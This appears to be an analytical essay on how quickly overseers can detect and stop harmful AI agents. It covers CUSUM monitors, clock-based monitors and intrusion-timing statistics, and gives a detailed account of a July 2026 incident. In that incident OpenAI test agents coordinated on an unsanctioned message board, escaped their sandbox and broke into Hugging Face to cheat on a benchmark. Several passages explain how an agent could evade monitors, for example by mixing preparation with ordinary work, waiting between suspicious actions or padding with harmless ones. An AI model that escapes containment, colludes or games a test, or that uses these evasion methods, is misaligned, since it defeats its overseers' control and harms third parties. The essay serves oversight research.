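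The reset in step 3 matters a great deal when preparation is long. Without it, harmless actions would keep lowering the total. In this example, 10,000 ordinary actions would bring the total to about −513, and the agent could then take some 6,000 suspicious actions before it returned to zero. People tend to give similar leeway to a colleague with a good record. Because of the reset, CUSUM does not respond more slowly as the harmless record grows.

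### How long detection takes

Once the preparation begins, the total rises by an average of D per action. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithms in step 1 over the actions of a dangerous run. It measures how much evidence a typical action supplies. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) notes that D is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

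The threshold depends on how many false alarms the overseer will accept. Harmless actions sometimes add up to a high total by chance, but from any given starting point the probability that they ever reach h is at most e⁻ʰ. If A is the mean number of actions between false alarms that the overseer wants, a threshold of ln(A) is enough to guarantee it. Gary Lorden proved this in 1971, according to *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024). A total that climbs by D per action reaches ln(A) after about

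delay ≈ ln(A) / D

actions. Lorden also proved that, when A is large, no method can do appreciably better than this in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls it the first optimality result for the problem.

The table takes A = 1,000,000 and an agent that acts every two seconds.

| Evidence per action, D | Actions before the alarm | Time before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
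| 0.5 | about 28 | 55 seconds |
| 0.084 (the credentials example) | about 164 | 5½ minutes |
| 0.01 | about 1,380 | 46 minutes |
| 0 | no bound | no bound |

These times cover only detection. If the intervention window were one minute, a monitor with D = 0.5 would leave five seconds for the queue, the decision and the stop.

At one false alarm per million actions, each agent triggers one every 23 days, and a company with 1,000 agents has to deal with one every 33 minutes. Tolerating more false alarms does little to shorten the delay. With A = 1,000, false alarms would be a thousand times as frequent, but the delay would only halve, because ln(1,000) is half of ln(1,000,000). Doubling D would also halve the delay, without adding any false alarms.

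Long preparation can help the overseer, because an agent that gives off very faint evidence for weeks does so many thousands of times. Even with D = 0.0001, the formula gives a detection delay of just over three days, so an agent that prepared for a month would be at serious risk of being caught. Preparation can keep looking harmless for months only if it is almost exactly like honest work.

A patient agent can make its preparation harder to detect by mixing it with ordinary work. Suppose only one in ten of the agent's actions in the credentials example belongs to the preparation. The agent then reads credentials in 2.8 per cent of its actions, against the normal 2 per cent. The preparation takes ten times as long, but D falls to about 0.0015 and the detection delay grows 58-fold, from 164 actions to about 9,500, or more than five hours.

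Ramtin and colleagues study the extreme case, an adversary who knows A, the average time between false alarms, and adapts to it. By staying close enough to normal behaviour, the adversary can make the average detection delay grow in proportion to A rather than to its logarithm. True alarms then take about as long to arrive as false ones. In their model, an adversary who stays closer to normal also does less damage per step. This trade-off doesn't protect against an agent that does no damage while it prepares and then does all of it in one call.

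### Where agents break the assumptions

The formula assumes that observations are independent, meaning that once the distribution is known, one action gives no further information about the next. But an agent's actions depend heavily on one another. A harmless agent that hits an error may read the same credentials file ten times while it looks for the cause, and nine reads in a row are enough to raise an alarm in the example above. Such repetition would make false alarms much more frequent than one per million actions.

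It also assumes that both distributions are known. Developers can estimate what ordinary work looks like from past runs, though the estimate goes out of date when they update the model or give it a new job. They have very few examples of dangerous preparation. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) covers distributions known only to lie within certain ranges. Its test is designed for the pair that is hardest to tell apart, so it takes longer to detect a change than a test built on the true distributions would.

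Finally, the method works by detecting a change in behaviour. An agent that has been preparing since its first day shows no change, and if developers estimate normal behaviour from that agent's own record, they will count the preparation as normal.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared real detectors with the formula on a different task. The detectors read a language model's output token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and tried to flag the point where the model began to make things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens and D estimated at 3.5, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, and they caught fewer than a third. They fell short mainly because their scores captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. If an agent monitor fell short by the same factor, the 55 seconds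 in the table would become eight or nine minutes. That is a guess from one task, but it's safer to treat the table as a best case than as a forecast.

### Predicting unsafe states

ProbGuard is a monitor that steps in when an agent's estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. It doesn't have to detect a change in the agent's behaviour, so it can warn of honest mistakes as well as attacks. In driving tests it gave 16 seconds of warning, but only in the best of seven scenarios.

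Wang and colleagues estimated the probabilities for each scenario from 30 runs in a driving simulator. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe runs, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three scenarios the warning came less than a second before, and the shortest warning time was a tenth of the time the monitor takes to do its calculation.

A stricter threshold gives longer warnings but more false alarms. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, and the monitor flagged every safe run. At 0.5, it flagged 75 per cent of them.

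Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a language-model agent doing simulated household tasks. Without the monitor, 40.6 per cent of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4 per cent of its tasks. Halting the agent at the strictest threshold cut unsafe runs to 2.6 per cent, but also cut task completion to 10.4 per cent. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt and letting it reconsider was a better compromise, with 14.1 per cent of runs unsafe and 47.7 per cent of tasks completed. But a warning relies on the agent wanting to avoid the harm, so it addresses only accidental harm.

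The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. An agent that read an access token an hour ago is more dangerous than one that never did, but the monitor will miss the difference unless its designers included token possession in the state. To do that, they must already have thought of tokens as a danger.

### Monitors that run on clock time

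Some monitors keep a running score that rises with each sign of trouble and halves after a fixed number of seconds. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) found that such monitors can fail badly on agents because the time between an agent's actions varies so much from one deployment to another.

Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent, keeping the actions the same but changing the gaps between them. The monitor's score was meant to represent the frustration a person would feel in the agent's place, so its half-life of 150 seconds was chosen to suit human emotions. With gaps of a second or less, the score crossed the threshold in every run and stayed above it, so the alarm never stopped. With gaps of 60 seconds, the alarm sounded in one run out of 20, and with gaps of 150 seconds or more it never sounded.

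A simpler monitor in the same study shows why. Each error adds 0.15 to the score, which again halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm sounds at 0.7. If the agent acts every second or two, five errors in a row trigger it. With a minute between actions, the score loses 24 per cent of its value before the next one. Even if every action is an error, the score can't rise above 0.15/0.242, or about 0.62, so the alarm never sounds.

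In Modgil's timing runs, the median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds, which would produce the constant alarm. Those runs used a small, fast model. A correction to the study limits the claim accordingly, because larger models in a commercial coding tool acted more slowly and their sessions were too short for the score to build up. Some common arrangements, such as long test suites and human approval, would push the gap well past a minute. A company that added an approval step to make its agent safer could therefore stop this kind of monitor from raising alarms without noticing.

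CUSUM counts actions rather than elapsed time, and in Modgil's test it raised alarms at exactly the same points regardless of the time gap. Raising an alarm only when the score first crosses the threshold also worked, with at most three alarms per run. Neither method protects against an agent trying to avoid detection. Such an agent can defeat a clock-based monitor by waiting between suspicious actions, and it can defeat an action-counting monitor by adding harmless actions between them.

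### People disagree about when to step in

To train or test a monitor, developers need examples of the moments when it should have intervened. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three people to mark such moments in one 56-action run, in which a coding agent struggled with a bug in an astronomy package. Working separately from the same written instructions, they flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Their agreement score was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

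This evidence comes from three people reviewing one run, in which the agent eventually fixed the bug and nothing dangerous happened. Reviewers might agree much better about a command that deletes a live database, but preparation usually looks more like the bug fix. The reviewers' instructions were also hard to get right. One reviewer at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with a clearer brief. AI judges did not solve the problem either. A small model never intervened, while larger ones with the full record called for one type of intervention on up to 32 per cent of actions.

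*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) rejects the idea that there is a true answer to which actions are risky. Some of the disagreement may be about costs, though, and these can be made explicit. According to *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), interrupting agents lowered their success rate by up to 26 percentage points on tasks they usually completed, and raised it by 2.8 points on a set they usually failed. Let p be the probability that a run is going to fail, r the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run, and d the chance that it spoils a good one. Interrupting helps if pr is greater than (1 − p)d, which means

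p > d / (r + d)

With r = 0.3 and d = 0.2, an overseer who considers a failure and a spoiled task equally bad should interrupt only if failure is at least 40 per cent likely. If the failure would be 1,000 times worse, the threshold falls to d/(1,000r + d), or about 0.07 per cent. Two reviewers could therefore agree about the evidence and still intervene at very different moments, because one has in mind a wasted afternoon and the other a lost database. A company can settle this difference in advance by deciding how bad each kind of harm would be.

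### Access as the sign

An overseer can also look at what an agent is able to do, regardless of its purpose. Records can show that an agent holds a token that can delete a database. In the XZ Utils case, anyone could see that Jia Tan was changing the code directly almost 14 months before the backdoor appeared, and building releases 11 months before it. If that access counts as the first usable sign, even a very slow reviewer had enough time to respond.

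This access could have justified a mild precaution, such as having a second person build each release, but it was hardly a reason for alarm, since thousands of honest maintainers have the same access. Such a precaution doesn't require judging anyone's character. On 29 February 2024, a developer proposed that systemd, the software that starts services on most Linux systems, should stop loading the XZ library automatically. The developer suspected nothing and only wanted to reduce the number of components systemd relied on, but Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack.

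Access is useful as a warning sign only if someone understands what it allows. The XZ backdoor attacked login software that does not itself use the XZ library. Several Linux distributions had modified that software to work with systemd, which did use the library. Someone reviewing Jia Tan's permissions would have seen control over a compression tool, and would have had to trace these dependencies to find control over logins.

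An agent's access is also a poor guide to when it will do harm if its job requires that access. The company whose agent pays suppliers can tell from the agent's access which calls to hold for a check, but not which of the 3,001 payments is the theft.

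## What cyber intrusion times measure

The XZ Utils attack took more than two years to prepare, but one case isn't enough to tell how much warning defenders usually get. Companies that investigate break-ins publish figures from hundreds of cases a year, ranging from 22 seconds to more than a year. The figures differ mainly because they measure different intervals. Nearly all these intervals start at the intruder's first access, while the intervention window starts at the first usable sign of danger.

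### Four measures of one intrusion

An invented ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment for the key, shows how the measures relate. At 09:00 on Monday an employee installs a fake browser update, which gives a criminal group control of the employee's laptop. The antivirus software logs a minor alert. The update also installs a backdoor for a second group, which has access 22 seconds later but does not use it until 22:00 on Wednesday. At 22:29 the second group moves from the laptop to a file server. It copies the company's data between 01:00 and 03:00 on Thursday, then encrypts the servers at 04:00 and leaves a ransom note. Staff find the note at 08:00.

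| Measure | Runs from first access until | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off time | a second criminal group has access | 22 seconds |
| Breakout time | the intruder moves onto a second system | 61 hours 29 minutes |
| Time to data theft | copying begins | 64 hours |
| Dwell time | someone detects the intrusion | 71 hours |

None of these times is the intervention window. If Monday's alert was a usable sign and the harm is the loss of the complete data, the window was 66 hours. If the alert looked just like hundreds of harmless ones, the first usable sign may have been the move to the file server, which would make the window 4 hours 31 minutes.

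Dwell time combines two periods that call for different remedies. With f for first access, s for the first usable sign and d for detection,

dwell time = (s − f) + (d − s)

Only the second period is a missed opportunity to detect the intrusion, because nobody could have known about it during the first, whereas in the second there was evidence that nobody acted on. In the invented case, the second period is either all 71 hours or the last nine and a half, depending on whether the antivirus alert counts as evidence. Published dwell times don't separate the two periods.

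### Dwell time covers only the intrusions that someone found

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies plant on network equipment, averaged 393 days.

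A year earlier, the overall median dwell time was 11 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the company's announcement of the report, suggests that intruders have become better at evading defences. The report also points to the large number of espionage and IT-worker cases. A caseload with more slow intrusions has a higher median even if no group has changed its behaviour. Better detection could also raise the median, because a company that finds a two-year-old intrusion adds a very long dwell time to the data.

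Dwell-time statistics leave out undiscovered intrusions, and nobody knows what proportion of all intrusions those are. Suppose intruders break into 100 networks, and investigators eventually find 60 of the intrusions, with a median dwell time of 14 days. If the other 40 all last longer than those 60, the median for all 100 is roughly the 50th-shortest dwell time. Only ten of the 60 known cases lasted longer than that, so the true median could easily be several months.

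Investigators may also be unable to tell when the intruder first got in. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, which covers less than a quarter of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' annual report on the attacks it handles, found firewalls that by default kept logs for seven days, or in some cases 24 hours. If the earliest surviving trace is later than the break-in, the recorded dwell time is too short.

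In ransomware cases, dwell time often measures how long attackers take to act. According to Mandiant, the attackers informed the victim in 44 per cent of these cases, usually to demand payment. The victim's own staff found 41 per cent, and outsiders such as the police reported the rest. When a ransom note ends the dwell time, the damage has already happened. Dwell time can therefore fall because defenders detect intrusions sooner or because attackers act sooner, which is worse for victims, and Sophos thinks both have happened.

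Even the 52 per cent of all Mandiant's cases that organisations detected themselves may include many late discoveries, because an administrator who finds the servers already encrypted has still detected something internally.

The figures also depend on who hires the investigators. Sophos' median dwell time was three days, about a fifth of Mandiant's. Sophos selected 661 cases from the year to October 2025, and 84 per cent of its data came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Mandiant sees more large companies and more foreign spies. Among Sophos' cases, the median was two days for customers who paid for continuous monitoring and five for those who called for help after an incident. Monitoring probably explains some of that gap, but customers who buy it may be more careful in other ways, and a company that can handle an intrusion alone may never call for help.

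These companies all sell detection or response, so they have a commercial reason to stress how fast attackers are. That may well influence which numbers they put in the headline, even if the numbers are accurate.

### Hand-off time is a transfer of access

The median hand-off time in Mandiant's report is 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Hand-off time is the time until a second group has access to the network. That group may not use the access for days, so a defender may have much longer than 22 seconds before the damage.

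Most of the fall comes from a change in how criminals cooperate. Groups that specialised in breaking in used to advertise their access on underground markets and wait for a buyer. Now they often work directly with a partner and install the partner's preferred malware during the break-in. The hand-off is then a step in an automatic installation, so it happens sooner without anyone having to work faster.

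The change still makes containment harder. After 22 seconds, blocking the first group's connection does not shut out the second, so the defender has to remove both. The second group can also start work as soon as it connects because its tools are already in place.

Mandiant recommends treating routine malware alerts as warnings of a more serious attack. Most such alerts lead to nothing, and a team that investigates each one as an emergency will soon have a long queue. But software can make the first response by cutting a laptop off from the network within seconds, and a false alarm would take up perhaps an hour of an employee's time. Thirty per cent of the ransomware attacks in Mandiant's data began with another group's earlier intrusion, which is evidence that the effort is worthwhile. Kutscher says that share is twice what it was in 2024.

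### Breakout time limits how cheaply a defender can respond

CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, defines breakout time as the time an intruder takes to move from the first system accessed to another. In its cases, criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025. The company calls this 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which puts the 2024 average at about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

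Before breakout, when the intruder moves to a second machine, a defender can contain the intrusion by isolating one machine. Afterwards, the defender has to find out where else the intruder has been, reset more passwords and perhaps shut down systems that people need. Breakout usually does no damage itself, so the point of no return tends to come later.

CrowdStrike's average leaves out some cases that matter to an overseer. It excludes intruders who never break out of the first machine, either because someone stops them or because they find everything they need there. The PocketOS agent, for example, did not need a second foothold. The average also covers only crime for profit, so it is a poor guide to how fast spies move, since they have less reason to rush.

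In one of CrowdStrike's cases, data began leaving the network within four minutes of the break-in. That interval is closer to what a defender needs to know, because it measures the time until harm begins. A defender may still have had time to stop the theft after that if the thief wanted a large archive, as in the earlier example of the 360-gigabyte transfer.

### Time to theft, and the hour at which it happens

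Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents investigated by the company's response team, Unit 42. It reports that attackers in the fastest cases took 72 minutes to get from first access to data theft. According to SecureWorld's article about the report, *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, that figure describes the fastest quarter of intrusions, and the equivalent a year earlier was 285 minutes. Most intrusions therefore took longer than 72 minutes, though Palo Alto Networks' *The Briefing Behind the 2026 Global IR Report* mentions thefts in under an hour.

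Sophos reports much slower attacks. In its cases, theft came 78.83 hours after the start of the attack and 1.87 hours before detection. The theft or its aftermath may have led to the detection, because copying a large amount of data produces unusual traffic and thieves often start encrypting files soon afterwards. The short gap may therefore not mean that defenders were close to preventing the theft, even though they would have had to detect the attack only 2 or 3 per cent sooner.

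Many of these networks contained earlier signs of the intrusion. Sophos found that intruders typically tried to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft service that controls accounts and permissions in most corporate networks, 3.4 hours after breaking in. If that attempt counts as a usable sign, the typical window before the theft was about 75 hours, though this is a rough estimate because it subtracts one typical value from another. Unit 42's investigators also often found the evidence in the logs afterwards, but during the attack, security staff had to piece it together from separate systems, and many organisations run 50 or more security products.

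Attacks also tend to come when fewer people are watching. In Sophos' data, criminals launched 88.1 per cent of ransomware and carried out 78.85 per cent of thefts outside business hours. These percentages exaggerate the pattern, because most of the week falls outside business hours. Sophos' chart of attack times uses a working week of ten-hour days, which covers 50 of the 168 hours, so 70 per cent of attacks would fall outside business hours even if they were spread evenly across the week. Per hour, ransomware was about three times as common outside business hours as during them, and theft about 1.6 times as common.

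Some attackers probably choose to attack at night, while others may be working office hours in another time zone. Either way, a company that measures its response time on weekday afternoons will underestimate how long it takes to respond to most attacks.

### The fake employees who do real work

The North Korean IT workers are the closest human parallel to an agent that works harmlessly for months before it does harm. They do their remote jobs well enough to keep them, and send much of their pay to the North Korean government. Their employers give them access, so there is no break-in to detect. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some had copied their employers' code and, once discovered, demanded money not to release it.

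Mandiant's median of 122 days is the time between a worker gaining access and being noticed, counting only workers who were noticed. It is not a reliable measure of preparation time, because in many cases there may have been no later attack to prepare for. If a company is barred from paying a sanctioned government, the harm begins with the first salary payment, whereas a worker who copies the company's code on the last day may do the harm in minutes.

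A full-time employee works about 700 hours in 122 days. An agent working day and night at five times human speed would do that much work in just under six days. It would not necessarily earn the same trust that quickly, because people decide when to grant more access, and they tend to decide based on how many days have passed.

The parallel is weaker for warning signs. An impostor has to hide their real identity and location, which leaves traces outside the work, such as a borrowed identity document, a laptop delivered to someone else's address, or remote-control software for using that laptop from abroad. Mandiant advises companies to look for unusual identity behaviour among employees and contractors. When a company installs an AI agent, the agent's identity is genuine, so checking it reveals nothing about what the agent will do.

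AI is also making the human scheme easier to run. CrowdStrike reports that the North Korean group it calls Famous Chollima used AI-generated personas to place more workers, and that the group's activity more than doubled in 2025.

### Volt Typhoon and NotPetya

The longest known preparation for sabotage lasted years. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying.

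The intruders relied on valid accounts and on tools already present in the networks, so most of their commands were ones an administrator might type. Such preparation is at most weakly suspicious. Yet the five years gave the defenders a long intervention window. The sabotage had not begun, and a month-long investigation would have been quick enough if something had prompted it.

NotPetya shows how little of such a window may remain once the harmful action starts. The malware, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, struck on 27 June 2017 through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. It copied itself from machine to machine and encrypted data that even paying the ransom could not restore. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that it took 45 seconds to bring down the network of a large Ukrainian bank and 16 seconds to infect part of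 a transport hub. Companies outside Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk, lost most of their computers the same day.

Researchers at the security company ESET traced the attackers' backdoor to an M.E.Doc update released on 14 April, 74 days before the attack. For a company that had installed that update, the breakout time could have been as long as 74 days, even though the malware then spread across its network in seconds. Breakout time includes any time the intruder spends waiting, so it is a poor guide to how fast an intrusion spreads.

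NotPetya fits the argument against relying on human review better than most of the criminal cases, since the harm was quick and irreversible. Its preparation fits less well, because the backdoor was a warning sign that anyone examining the update closely could have found, though nobody is known to have done so in time.

### When the attacker is an AI

The companies disagree about whether AI explains the faster attacks of 2025. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks attribute much of the acceleration to AI. Mandiant says it does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Sophos' responders confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker all year, a fake video that the intended victim reported. The companies disagree partly because an email or script written by AI may look just like one written by a person. All of these figures predate the models of late 2026.

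In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that clearly relied on AI. It attributed the campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's operators used Anthropic's coding agent for 80 to 90 per cent of the work and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second. It also reported some false discoveries, which slowed the attackers because they had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and took ten days to map it, banning accounts as it found them.

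Apart from the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face in July 2026, the best available timings of an AI working alone come from a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, compromised the network in all 12 runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a fastest time of 5 hours 18 minutes. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours.

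The criminals were faster than the AI, with the fastest quarter of their cases reaching data theft in 72 minutes, but they had far easier targets. Unit 42 found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in over 90 per cent of its cases, while the AI had to discover new weaknesses in a network that experts had reviewed. The AI Security Institute does not give a human time for the same task, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, an earlier and much easier test.

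Some news coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months the institute spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares breaking into a network with designing one.

The test conditions also limit what a defender can conclude from the times. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards. A setup error also gave the model more access at the start than intended, so the times apply to an intruder who already has a foothold. No security team was watching, so the test did not measure dwell time or show how much longer the model would have taken if it had needed to stay hidden. A real company's network would usually be larger, which gives an intruder more to search but also more ways in. The model had no internet access during the test and might have been faster with it.

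An AI attacker can also make many attempts at once. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a period of at most 96 hours. Half of the 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours and the others at least 5.3, for a total of more than 120 hours, so some must have overlapped. At a median cost of $168 a run, an attacker could afford to send a dozen copies against the same company. The defender would then have to respond before the fastest copy finished, which in this test would cut the time available from 15.4 hours to 5.3. On a live network, a dozen intruders would probably also produce more activity for the defender to detect.

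Human intruders spend much of an intrusion asleep, waiting for a buyer or deciding what to do next. If an AI removes those pauses, the 75 hours between the approach to Active Directory and the theft in Sophos' cases could shrink to a small fraction. The fastest breakout times would shrink less, because an attack that breaks out in 27 seconds already leaves little time for human decisions.

These measures don't fit well when a company has deployed the agent itself. The agent's first access is the day it was installed, and moving between systems may be part of its job. Counting from installation could give a long dwell time to an agent that first misbehaved today. An overseer should instead start counting when the agent first departs from its assigned work, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token it had not been given.

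### Which times bear on the intervention window

Time to theft is the closest measure of the intervention window if the first access itself gives a usable sign. A reviewer who responds in 5 minutes 42 seconds, as in the earlier example, would then have more than an hour to spare in stopping a theft that begins after 72 minutes, but would be too late to prevent the start of the theft that began within four minutes. Engineers design for the shortest time available, so the four-minute case matters more to a company with irreplaceable secrets than Sophos' typical 79 hours. If the first usable sign comes after the break-in, all of these windows are shorter.

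Breakout time is the deadline for containing the intrusion on one machine, though a company that misses it can often still prevent the worst harm with more work. Hand-off time only limits how long defenders can stop the intrusion by shutting out the first group alone.

Dwell time does not directly measure the intervention window, because an intrusion can be detected long before the point of no return or long after it. It is better evidence of missed opportunities, although some unknown part of it passed before there was anything to notice. Spies and false employees went undetected for long periods because either no usable sign had reached the records or nobody had recognised it, so their dwell times don't show that human reviewers respond too slowly. For most of the 122 days, a reviewer who needed a week would have been fast enough.

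## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents, hour by hour

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and later into OpenAI's own research systems. Both companies have published timelines to the minute, which make it possible to distinguish a lack of warning signs from a slow response.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, without some of the safeguards in its products, to measure their full ability. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the research model did most of the damage. They attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

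Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and studied more than 1,000 transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's response, so the times for that response come only from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

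### Six weeks of early signs

On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file for its task asked other agents for it in a note left in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and by 26 May some had also used the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. The agents obtained nothing from inside Hugging Face's systems until more than six weeks later.

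On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, quotes OpenAI as admitting that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

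A monitor had raised the alarm and people had investigated it, so the failure on 27 June was one of judgement. The reasons for it remain unclear, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's account omits the employees' reasoning. Hacking may have looked normal in a test of hacking. A network scan is weak evidence of danger if agents often scan networks in harmless ExploitGym runs, but an improvised message board among agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart is much stronger evidence.

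Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken administrator control, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 (all times are UTC). They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

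The quick rebuild restored the service but did not address what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not then know that the message board existed or understand why the communication mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

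Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the later attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to runs that started in July. OpenAI would have had to suspend such tests until it understood how the agents were communicating.

Getting stuck was also a sign that an agent might misbehave. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board. Like the agent at PocketOS, they strayed from their assigned tasks after getting stuck, and a monitor can detect that an agent is stuck without knowing its intentions.

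### From internet access to Hugging Face's source code

The table shows what the agents gained at each stage. The times for control of a machine and for administrator access come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction. The other times come from OpenAI.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained | Time since the previous step |
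|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Access to the internet | – |
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 working Hugging Face user credentials, already exposed online | 57 h 35 min |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Internal configuration from a Hugging Face server | 18 h 57 min |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a server | 11 h 29 min |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Full control of one machine | 3 h 46 min |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Administrator access to several groups of machines | 2 h 50 min |
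| 12 July, 17:28 | A copy of a private 731-megabyte test file | 18 h 45 min |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Private source code | 7 h 22 min |

The agents gained administrator access 6 hours 36 minutes after their first command. OpenAI reports that they took just under 13 hours to go from one server to administrator and machine-level access across multiple groups of machines.

The shortest interval, which is not in the table, began at 04:35 on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face. Three minutes later, the file caused a server to disclose its internal configuration. If the upload was the first usable sign, the intervention window for preventing the disclosure was three minutes. But the agent had built the file by 03:12, so a monitor at OpenAI that recognised its purpose then would have had 86 minutes. Hugging Face could not have seen the file before the upload.

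Defenders had far more time to prevent the theft of the source code, which came 44 hours after the first disclosure. A team that took several hours to respond could still have protected the code. The disclosure caused harm quickly, but most of the intrusion happened more slowly than the PocketOS deletion.

The sources differ on some of these times. Hugging Face dates the agents' first root-level command on an outside machine they used as a base to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed root access there to 11:34, more than seven hours later. The companies worked from different and incomplete logs, so the intervals are not accurate to the minute. In *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Axios cites a Bloomberg report that the attack took hours where a human would have needed weeks. "Hours" describes the central part of the attack, on 11 July, better than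 the whole campaign.

That day also had too many actions for anyone to review one by one. Investigators at Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the four-and-a-half-day campaign, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). On 11 July alone there were 7,677, or one every 11 seconds on average. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would have needed 64 hours to review that day's actions. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), but failed attempts may still leave a record for the defender.

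New agents also joined quickly. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents active on the board during the attack and found that more than 90 per cent soon took part. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended together. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the slowdown was not the company's response to it.

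### How Hugging Face detected and contained the attack

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, even though it had only its own system logs and did not know who the attacker was. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and a record of their steps. The agents also disguised much of the data they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually found.

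Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts with helping to connect several of them. But the attack was detected late. According to noze, several layers of the company's security system produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time.

The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the last recovered action came at 14:14, 57 hours 36 minutes after the first disclosure and 46 hours after the first command. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also puts the time inside Hugging Face at about two and a half days. That is an upper limit on how long Hugging Face took to stop the agents, because the last action came after the cut-off. A response that slow would come far too late to save the source code.

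The agents entered on a Saturday and lost access on a Monday. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. It doesn't say how much of the 57 hours was due to the weekend, but the change suggests weekend cover was one weakness.
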